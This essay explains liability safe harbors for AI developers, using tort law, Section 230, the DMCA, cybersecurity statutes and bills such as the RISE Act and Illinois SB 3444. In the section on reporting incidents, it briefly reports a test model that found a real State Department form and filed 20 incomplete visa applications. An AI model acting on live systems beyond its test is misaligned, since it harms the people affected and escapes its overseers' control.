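# Liability safe harbors for AI developers who follow standards or certification

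## What a liability safe harbor is and what it changes

A liability safe harbor is a rule that protects a defendant from some or all liability if it has met stated conditions. Here that mostly means tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed, which they enforce through private lawsuits. American law already has several safe harbors. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects websites that remove infringing copies when notified, and some states protect companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed similar protection for AI developers. Under these proposals, a developer that publishes information about its models, follows a risk framework or obtains a safety certificate (as in California's bill SB 813) would face fewer or weaker lawsuits when its system hurts someone.

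In March 2024, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed safe harbors among the open questions about AI in *Liability Rules and Standards*. Few of the people who sent the agency comments discussed them. Some of those who did doubted that companies should have safe harbors for harm their systems cause, while others wanted them for researchers who test those systems.

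The main dispute is whether a safe harbor's conditions improve safety more than the lawsuits it prevents would have. That depends partly on what an injured person can win in court today.

### The position without a safe harbor

A person harmed by an AI system can usually sue in negligence, product liability, or both. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable developer would have, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, concludes that developers of the most capable models already have considerable exposure to negligence claims, at least where carelessness leads to physical injury or property damage. Purely financial or emotional harm is harder to recover for.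 Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes helping claimants on two points where they would struggle now. Courts would extend the duty of care to some of these financial and emotional harms, and they would borrow the "malfunction doctrine" of product liability, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed.

Product liability law covers harm caused by defective products. Part of it is strict liability, which applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The claimant must still show that the item was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A defect can be in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of case law, defines a manufacturing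 defect as a departure from the product's design. That definition fits chatbots poorly, because a model that gives a harmful answer is normally running as its developer built it. Suits therefore concentrate on design and warnings. Some courts judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

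The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how lawyers combine these theories. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam killed himself, pleaded defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI disputed causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it. In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge coordinated the suit with at least eight others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Whether a chatbot is a product remains unsettled in most places. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a product claim over another teenager's suicide to proceed, without deciding whether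 the app was defective. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the court treated the app as a product only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas it expressed.

A developer in such a case may tell the jury that it followed the rules, but that argument is rarely decisive. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a 1928 gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and few tug owners at the time supplied one. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. The same principle applies to official rules under the Restatement. Under section 16 of its volume on physical and emotional harm, compliance with a statute is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find that the defendant should have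 done more. Section 4 of the volume on product liability treats a product's compliance with safety regulations in the same way.

Violating a safety rule counts more heavily against a defendant than complying with one counts in its favor. A product that violates an applicable safety regulation is defective under section 4, and Lawfare's analysis notes that courts often treat the breach of a protective statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance carries less weight because most safety rules set a minimum, and the people who wrote them may never have considered the danger that injured the claimant, or may have considered it years earlier.

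### Five forms of protection

A safe harbor changes the legal effect of compliance, and the change can be small or large. Suppose a developer's chatbot holds a safety certificate from an approved private body. Three months after certification, an employee reports that the chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a common painkiller in long conversations. Managers delay fixing the problem. A user follows such advice, damages her liver and sues the developer for negligence.

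If the certificate is only **evidence of care**, the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* still applies. The user must prove that the developer was careless, and the jury weighs her evidence, the employee's report, against the developer's certificate. She probably wins, because the certificate does not address a danger discovered after it was issued.

A **rebuttable presumption** is a conclusion the court must accept, here that the developer took due care, unless evidence overcomes it. Its effect is limited because a claimant in negligence already carries the burden of proof. It matters most against a claimant who has only a general complaint that the chatbot was unsafe, and more if the statute requires unusually strong evidence in rebuttal. The employee's report is specific evidence of carelessness, so this user probably still wins, provided her lawyers can obtain it before trial.

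An **affirmative defense** defeats a claim if the defendant proves certain facts, even where the claimant has otherwise proved her case. The developer must now prove that it met the safe harbor's conditions, for example that its certificate was valid on the day and covered this version of the model. If it succeeds, the user loses even though she has shown that managers ignored the report. Her best hope is to dispute what the conditions require, for instance by arguing that a certified developer had to act on known hazards.

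**Immunity** bars a type of claim, so the court never decides whether the developer took enough care. The developer needs to show only that it belongs to the protected class and that the law bars this type of suit. If it does, it wins, perhaps before the user's lawyers have seen the report. In practice, the line between immunity and an affirmative defense is blurred, because immunity can also carry conditions that the defendant has to satisfy.

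The strongest form is **preemption**, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort law. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so a federal statute that preempts them removes the user's claim in all fifty states, and her state legislature cannot restore it. She loses unless Congress has provided a federal remedy. A federal agency might still penalize the developer, but the penalty would not go toward her medical bills.

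These labels leave much undecided, so a fuller description of any particular safe harbor has to answer four questions. The first is what earns the protection, which could be a published document, a framework, a certificate or a regulator's approval. The second is which claims it covers. It might cover strict liability only, negligence as well, or just punitive damages, which courts award on top of the claimant's loss to punish or deter. The third is whether it protects the developer alone or also the businesses that build on its model and the body that certified it. The fourth is what forfeits the protection.

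The last question would often settle the painkiller case. If ordinary negligence forfeits the protection, the safe harbor doesn't help the developer in a negligence suit, because the user defeats it by proving the negligence she already had to prove. It would still protect the developer from strict liability. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from reasonable care, and recklessness is the conscious disregard of a serious risk. Managers who read the report, understood it and did nothing were plausibly reckless. If the report sat unread in a queue, they were negligent, perhaps grossly so. Under a clause that removes protection only for intentional harm, the developer stays protected in both cases.

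### Drugs, devices and pesticides

Legislatures have tried strong forms of safe harbor before, in industries where a regulator approves products. In 1995 Michigan made drug manufacturers immune from product liability suits. Under the conditions listed in MichiganVotes' *2023 Senate Bill 410 / Public Act 285* (2023), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to have approved the drug, the drug and its label had to match that approval, the approval had to remain in force, and the company must not have obtained it by fraud. A company lost the immunity if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to deny or withdraw approval, or if it bribed an FDA official, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, but not if it was merely careless.

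Even the fraud exception was hard to use. In 2004 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that federal law preempted the exception unless the FDA itself had found fraud. A second appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings in place. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that Michigan courts dismissed several high-stakes cases under the statute and that few plaintiffs avoided it.

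No other state kept such broad immunity for drug makers. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed its repeal in December 2023, and the repeal took effect in February 2024. *Governor Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable* (2023), from the Michigan Governor's Office, describes Michigan as the last state to end such immunity. Drug makers there still have weaker protection in place of immunity, because a rebuttable presumption of non-liability and caps on non-economic damages remain, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker in *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*.

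The U.S. Supreme Court reached opposite results for two products that the FDA had approved. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery, and the Court held that the FDA's approval preempted the suit. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug, and the Court let her recover despite the FDA-approved label. The difference is partly statutory, because Congress had written a preemption clause for medical devices but none for prescription drugs. The depth of the FDA's review explains much of the rest. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application of the catheter's type, and the manufacturer could not then change the device without permission. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had denied the same protection to devices that entered the market by a shorter route, with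 about 20 hours of review. In Levine's case, the manufacturer could strengthen its warning without waiting for the FDA, and the trial court had found no sign that the agency gave more than passing attention to the injection method that injured her.

The Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) extended *Riegel* to pesticides. A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because the weedkiller Roundup bore no cancer warning. The Court held 7–2 that federal law preempted his claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had concluded several times that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and Monsanto was legally required to use the label the agency had approved. The majority stressed that the company was relying on this specific finding about cancer warnings, not merely on the product's registration. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court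 had been more favorable to farmers who said that a pesticide had ruined their crop, a matter the EPA had chosen not to review. Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* explains that the *Durnell* majority distinguished *Bates* because the agency does examine safety claims at registration.

Some objections remain even when the review is deep. According to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, the two dissenters in *Durnell* warned that manufacturers may now have less reason to seek a new label when they learn of a new risk. This is the same problem as with the ignored employee's report. The problem is greater for AI because no US agency examines general-purpose chatbots before release the way the FDA examines catheters. A private certificate issued without considering painkiller doses is much more like the label in *Wyeth* than the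 device in *Riegel*.

The Trump administration has nonetheless proposed preemption without requiring any review. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The recommendation includes no standard for developers to meet and specifies no conduct that would forfeit the protection. The framework also advises Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, so there would be no equivalent of the EPA to conduct a review.

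It is uncertain how far the clause would reach. It would not apply to the painkiller suit, where no third party broke the law. It might well apply to a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. But the White House would also preserve state "laws of general applicability", and ordinary negligence law seems to fit that description. It is also unclear whether an award of compensation "penalizes" anyone.

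Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, sees a further problem in distinguishing a developer's design from a user's conduct, because the two produce a chatbot's output together. Minnesota's ban on "nudification", for example, forbids sites and apps to let users generate realistic fake nudes of identifiable people, according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI's bid to block Minnesota's ban on nudify apps*. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech, and in September 2026 a federal court refused to suspend it while the case continues, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Under the White House clause, xAI could also argue that Minnesota was punishing it for what users do. Minnesota could reply that the ban governs how a company builds its product,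 or that it protects children, which the framework leaves to the states. Tran expects that legislatures facing such arguments would settle for narrow, easily defended rules.

### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, may already give developers a different, unconditional kind of protection. It provides that no "interactive computer service" shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user defames someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Congress acted because courts had held services that removed some offensive posts liable for the ones they missed, which gave services a reason not to moderate at all. But the protection does not depend on whether or how well a platform moderates.

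Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer only for information provided by "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If the developer is even partly responsible for the chatbot's output, that output does not come from "another" provider, and Section 230 does not apply.

Lawyers who argue that Section 230 covers generative AI treat the model as a neutral tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the firm Katten, start from rulings that protect platforms whose software treats lawful and unlawful advertisements alike. They argue that a generative advertising tool should have the same protection because its output depends on what the user puts in. Collin Walke, another lawyer, quoted in Fortune (2025), expects courts to keep stretching Section 230 as far as they can.

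But when a chatbot gives a wrong number for a safe dose, the user has supplied only the question. Krista Baughman, writing in the Daily Journal in February 2026, argues that Section 230 should not protect a false statement that did not exist until the chatbot produced it. Following the law professor Eugene Volokh, she adds that people also build sentences from words they have met before, and that this does not excuse them from defamation. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover chatbots, as Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media. These arguments fit the text of the statute better, at least for a chatbot that composes its own answers.

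The closest ruling so far concerns advertising. Investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, alleging that Meta's own AI tool had written some of the false text. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss that suit, *Bouck v. Meta*, under Section 230. On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs had complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets *Bouck* to mean that newly generated material may fall outside the statute. That reasoning would apply more strongly to a chatbot that writes a whole reply. But *Bouck* is one trial court's view of unproven allegations, and the judge dismissed the case in June because federal securities law barred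 it. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell, finds the same division in other rulings. Platforms that use AI to moderate their users' posts have kept their protection, but those that use it to write or rewrite content may lose it.

Section 230 became less valuable to defendants in August 2026, even where it applies. Meta, facing thousands of suits over addictive design, tried to appeal immediately when a trial judge refused it full protection. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), holding that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from suit. A company that loses the point early must therefore normally go through trial before it can appeal. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Section 230* coverage, objected that quick dismissal of bad cases had been the statute's main benefit. The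 ruling also matters for drafting any AI safe harbor, because the court noted that when Congress wants to spare a defendant the trial itself, it says so explicitly, as it did for makers of emergency medical products.

Some members of Congress want federal law to expose AI developers to liability. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader discussion draft in March 2026, two days before the White House published its framework. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would make developers liable under both negligence and strict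 liability and repeal Section 230 after two years.

The value of a safe harbor depends largely on how much liability a developer would face without it. A developer gains from qualifying only if the liability it avoids exceeds the cost of meeting the conditions. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages and legal fees, a safe harbor would halve that, and the required standard costs $15 million to meet. Qualifying would save the developer $35 million. But if Section 230 already blocked claims accounting for 80 percent of the expected expense, only $20 million would remain. The safe harbor would then save $10 million, and the developer would lose $5 million by qualifying. A broad version of the White House clause would similarly reduce the safe harbor's value in suits over misuse.

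Section 230 concerns published information, so even if courts read it broadly, AI developers could still be liable for some harms, such as a software agent deleting a customer's files. But most current lawsuits involve chatbots. For those, a legislature that wants to offer liability protection in exchange for safety measures needs courts to keep reading Section 230 narrowly, or Congress to write that reading into law.

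## Protection for publishing information or following a framework

A company can qualify for some safe harbors by publishing a document, following a framework or responding to complaints, without first getting approval from an outside body. It has to prove that it did so only if someone sues. The best-known American example is Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998.

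### Notice and takedown

Copyright owners feared that the internet would make copying effortless, and internet companies feared liability for what their users copied. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Congress offered to protect online services from damages for their users' infringement if they helped copyright owners stop it.

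For a site that stores users' files, the procedure works like this:

1. The site registers an agent to receive complaints.
2. A copyright owner sends the agent a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy.
3. The site promptly removes the copy and tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may reply, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake.
5. If the user does so, the site restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued the user.

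A site loses the protection if it knows about an infringing file and leaves it up, even if no one has sent it a notice. It must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers' accounts.

Takedown works for files because each file has an address where anyone can check whether it has been removed. If a user reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the developer cannot find that answer and delete it, because the model generates each answer anew. A filter or further training may stop the answer in the reported conversation, but a slightly different question may bring it back. The developer can reduce the error rate and measure the reduction, but a statute would then have to specify an acceptable rate. The repeat-infringer rule transfers more easily, because a developer can close the account of someone who keeps asking for malware.

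A broad reading of Section 230 would make an AI safe harbor less valuable, and the DMCA's safe harbor has already lost value in the same way. The internet provider Cox could not use the safe harbor because it had no reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers, and a jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out the verdict in *Cox v. Sony*, so Cox escaped liability without the safe harbor. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough.

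Sony argued that this reading would leave the safe harbors with no effect. The majority replied that the safe harbors are only a defense and create no liability of their own. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's reasoning consigned the safe harbor "to obsolescence", according to Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026). In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, however, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep complying for an extra layer of protection. That seems plausible in the short run, since the large platforms have already paid for the staff and software. A new company has much less reason to build a compliance system after *Cox*.

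The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling also makes it harder to sue AI developers when their users generate infringing material.

### Cybersecurity frameworks

State data-breach laws are a closer model for AI, because they reward a company for managing a risk in advance. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. The frameworks these laws recognize include security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ISO 27000 series and the controls published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. No regulator approves a company's security program, so the company must show in court that it had one and followed it.

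| Law | What earns protection | What it blocks | What forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) | A written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | Tort claims that poor security caused a breach | Falling out of line with the framework, including its revisions |
| Utah (2021) | A similar program, in place at the time of the breach | Claims over poor security and, on further conditions, over the response to the breach | Actual notice of the threat that led to the breach, without timely action |
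| Connecticut (2021) | A similar program | Punitive damages only | Gross negligence, or willful or wanton conduct |
| Texas (2025) | A program scaled to the size of the business, which must have fewer than 250 employees | Punitive damages only | Having no such program in place at the time of the breach |

The Connecticut and Texas safe harbors both protect against punitive damages, but Connecticut's forfeiture rule makes its protection much weaker. Connecticut courts award punitive damages mainly for reckless or intentional wrongdoing, and roughly the same conduct forfeits the protection, so the law blocks very few awards. Texas allows punitive damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, and its safe harbor has no exception for such conduct. A small Texas business with a compliant program can therefore be grossly negligent and still avoid punitive damages.

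Utah's rule on ignored warnings would be the most useful one to copy for AI. Under a similar rule, the developer in the painkiller case would lose its defense no matter which framework it had followed.

There is little public evidence that these laws changed how companies protect data. Many businesses adopt the same frameworks because insurers and large customers ask for them, so the statutes' effect is hard to isolate. Reported decisions that depend on Ohio's defense are also hard to find. Most breach suits are dismissed or settled before a court examines the company's security program in detail. Ohio's law also covers only torts, so claimants can add contract claims that the defense doesn't reach. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, objecting that it would protect companies that only "substantially" complied and so encourage them to do the minimum.

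### AI risk frameworks and self-assessment

Texas and Colorado applied the idea to AI. Both relied on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. The framework has no pass mark, and each organization decides how much risk to accept. That makes compliance harder to judge than in cybersecurity, where an auditor can check whether a company requires a second login step.

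The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect in January 2026. Among other things, it forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to incite self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Fines can reach $200,000 per violation. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognized framework. A company also has a defense if it discovers the violation through testing or user feedback.

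Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It offered an affirmative defense to a company that found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework or an equivalent. No company had a chance to use the defense because the act was replaced before it took effect. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that the legislature postponed the act until June 30, 2026, and that Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026.

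Neither defense protects a developer from a private tort suit. Only the state attorney general can enforce TRAIGA, and the same was true of Colorado's original act. The injured painkiller user would sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, where following the NIST framework is only evidence of care.

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went further in letting developers assess themselves. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety protocols and to be able to shut the models down. Early versions let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of these duties for a model if it concluded that it could reasonably rule out that the model had, or was close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The assessment had to leave a margin for safety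 and account for later modifications by other people. One way to qualify was to show that the model would perform worse on the relevant benchmarks than a model that was already exempt. The developer then had to certify its conclusion to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

A developer that was wrong in good faith would still have complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. Critics objected that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so an honest company would hesitate to sign. Legislators removed the exemption in summer 2024. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which spared smaller developers without requiring them to certify anything. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Even the early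 versions would have exempted a developer only from the bill's own duties, so people harmed by an exempt model could still have sued for negligence.

### Reporting incidents

SB 1047's good-faith rule protected a developer that reported its own mistake. Developers now face a similar question about whether reporting an incident increases their liability, because a candid report to the government can become a claimant's best evidence.

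In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's new AI task force responded by declaring that developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traces the demand to Anthropic's disclosures.

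At the task force's meeting on November 12, members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The discussion concerned victims of attacks, such as banks and energy companies, more than AI developers. It produced no rule or new legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

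The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire on December 11, 2026, protects companies from being sued for sharing information about cyber threats in the ways it allows. Customers can still sue over the carelessness that let an attacker in. In aviation law, a claimant in a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but she can prove the same facts in other ways. Either approach would encourage reporting while doing little to weaken injured people's claims. Immunity for the reported harm itself would weaken those claims much more, because a company could escape liability for a harm by reporting it.

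### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed giving AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect developers from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional has specialized training, a government license and a duty of care to clients, and exercises independent judgment when using the tool.

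If a doctor asked a chatbot about a painkiller and prescribed the dangerous dose it recommended, the patient could not sue a developer that had met the bill's conditions, but could sue the doctor for malpractice. The bill would not apply if the patient had asked the chatbot directly, so it would not affect suits like *Raine v. OpenAI*. The bill defines developers to include companies that sell someone else's model under their own brand, so those companies could also qualify for protection.

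To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The **model card** describes the product's training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The **model specification** contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the hidden system prompt that the model receives before a user's question, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. A developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failures.

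These disclosures are demanding, but the standard for the model card is partly relative, because the card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers. If the whole industry discloses little, a thin card might be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand refused to let an industry set its own standard of care, and the bill would partly restore that power.

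A developer loses the immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct, but keeps it for ordinary and even gross negligence. The bill also requires a developer to update its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. A developer that misses this deadline loses the immunity only if the failure to update causes a later injury. If a doctor never reads model cards, the developer could argue that the doctor would have prescribed the same dose anyway and that its immunity survives. The bill requires only that the developer disclose the problem, so a developer that published an accurate warning would comply even if it left the chatbot unrepaired, although a court might eventually call the delay reckless.

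The bill would override state tort law wherever the immunity applies, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (*To establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers*, 2025). It was proposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but has not become law, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not act.

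### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, required less disclosure and protected developers from liability for much larger harms. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. They would not be liable for a "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

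The thresholds produce an odd result. A developer whose model helped someone make a nerve agent would face an ordinary negligence suit if the attack killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but the protection would apply if one more person died.

To qualify for the protection, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, adhere to it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments. It lost the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer could skip both publications if it reasonably expected no material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This exemption resembles SB 1047's self-assessment, but without the perjury clause.

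A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The bill did not require the models to do well in that evaluation.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, also quotes two law professors who work on AI liability. Anat Lior said the law typically imposes liability for highly dangerous activities regardless of fault, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for developers. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers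 would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events by meeting a weak requirement.

OpenAI backed away from the safe harbor in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support it. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards and had said nothing about liability. That account is hard to reconcile with the record, since the bill's main effect was to limit liability and its sponsor, as Transformer notes, had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

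The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which lists no committee vote. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual outside audits of leading developers' safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

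### What a published report can show

The main objection to both bills is that publishing a report does not make a system safe. A developer could accurately report that its model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of fifty and still qualify under the RISE Act, provided that releasing the model was not reckless. Neither bill would require anyone to check the report before the protection applied, so a court would examine it only after someone had been hurt.

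Supporters reply that disclosure lets other people manage the risk. The RISE Act's findings state that professionals need to know a tool's capabilities and limits to judge where it is suitable, and that courts need to know them to divide responsibility fairly. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that SB 3444's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

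The reply is somewhat persuasive for the RISE Act. A hospital can compare model cards and refuse to buy a product with a high error rate, and a doctor who relies on a bad product risks a malpractice suit. The reply is much weaker for SB 3444. People killed by a chemical weapon did not choose the model that helped to make it, and could not have protected themselves by reading the model's transparency report. State officials might have acted on such a report, but the bill gave them no power to reject an inadequate protocol.

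## Protection for certification by an approved private body

Other proposals would protect a developer only after an outside body has approved its safety work. The closest American precedent is the SAFETY Act of 2002, under which the federal government itself grants approval.

### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it worried that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from selling anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) explain the two levels of protection the department can grant.

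Designation, the lower level, caps the seller's liability after an act of terrorism at an amount of insurance that the department sets for each product, and it rules out punitive damages. The department weighs how well the technology works, how much liability the seller faces and whether the seller would keep the product off the market without protection. It cannot require so much insurance that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price.

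For certification, the higher level, the department must also conclude that the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's own specifications and is safe for its intended use. The seller then benefits from the government contractor defense, which courts developed for companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Under the act, this benefit is a rebuttable presumption, but it is much closer to immunity because a claimant can overcome it only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in what it told the department during the review. Evidence that the seller ignored a warning a year after certification, for example, would not overcome the presumption.

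The best-known test of the act involved MGM Resorts, which had no certificate of its own. MGM owned the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas and the concert ground below it, where a gunman firing from the hotel killed 58 people and injured more than 850 on October 1, 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) reported that the company sued survivors to claim immunity under the act. MGM based its claim on its security contractor's services, which the department had certified less than six months before the shooting, according to Claims Journal (2018).

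The argument had some basis in the department's regulations, which state that victims may sue only the seller of an approved technology, not its customers. But the department had not determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, thought MGM was reading the law far too broadly. MGM settled for $800 million without admitting liability, and insurers covered $751 million of it, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020).

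An AI safe harbor could usefully copy the insurance requirement, which leaves some money for victims even when the law limits the seller's liability. It would also need a rule for products that change after approval, because AI developers update their models far more often than most sellers redesign a scanner, and a certificate could soon describe a model no longer in use. An early version of the department's rules ended protection automatically if the seller made a significant modification. Sellers objected that claimants would call any routine change significant after the fact. The final rule requires a seller to notify the department only if a change would take the product outside the scope of its approval.

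The reason for the act applies less to AI, because developers already sell their products without special protection. The cap, set at the amount of insurance a developer can reasonably buy, could also leave victims with very little if insurers are still unwilling to cover advanced AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2025 that no insurer really wanted to cover it because nobody could model the risks.

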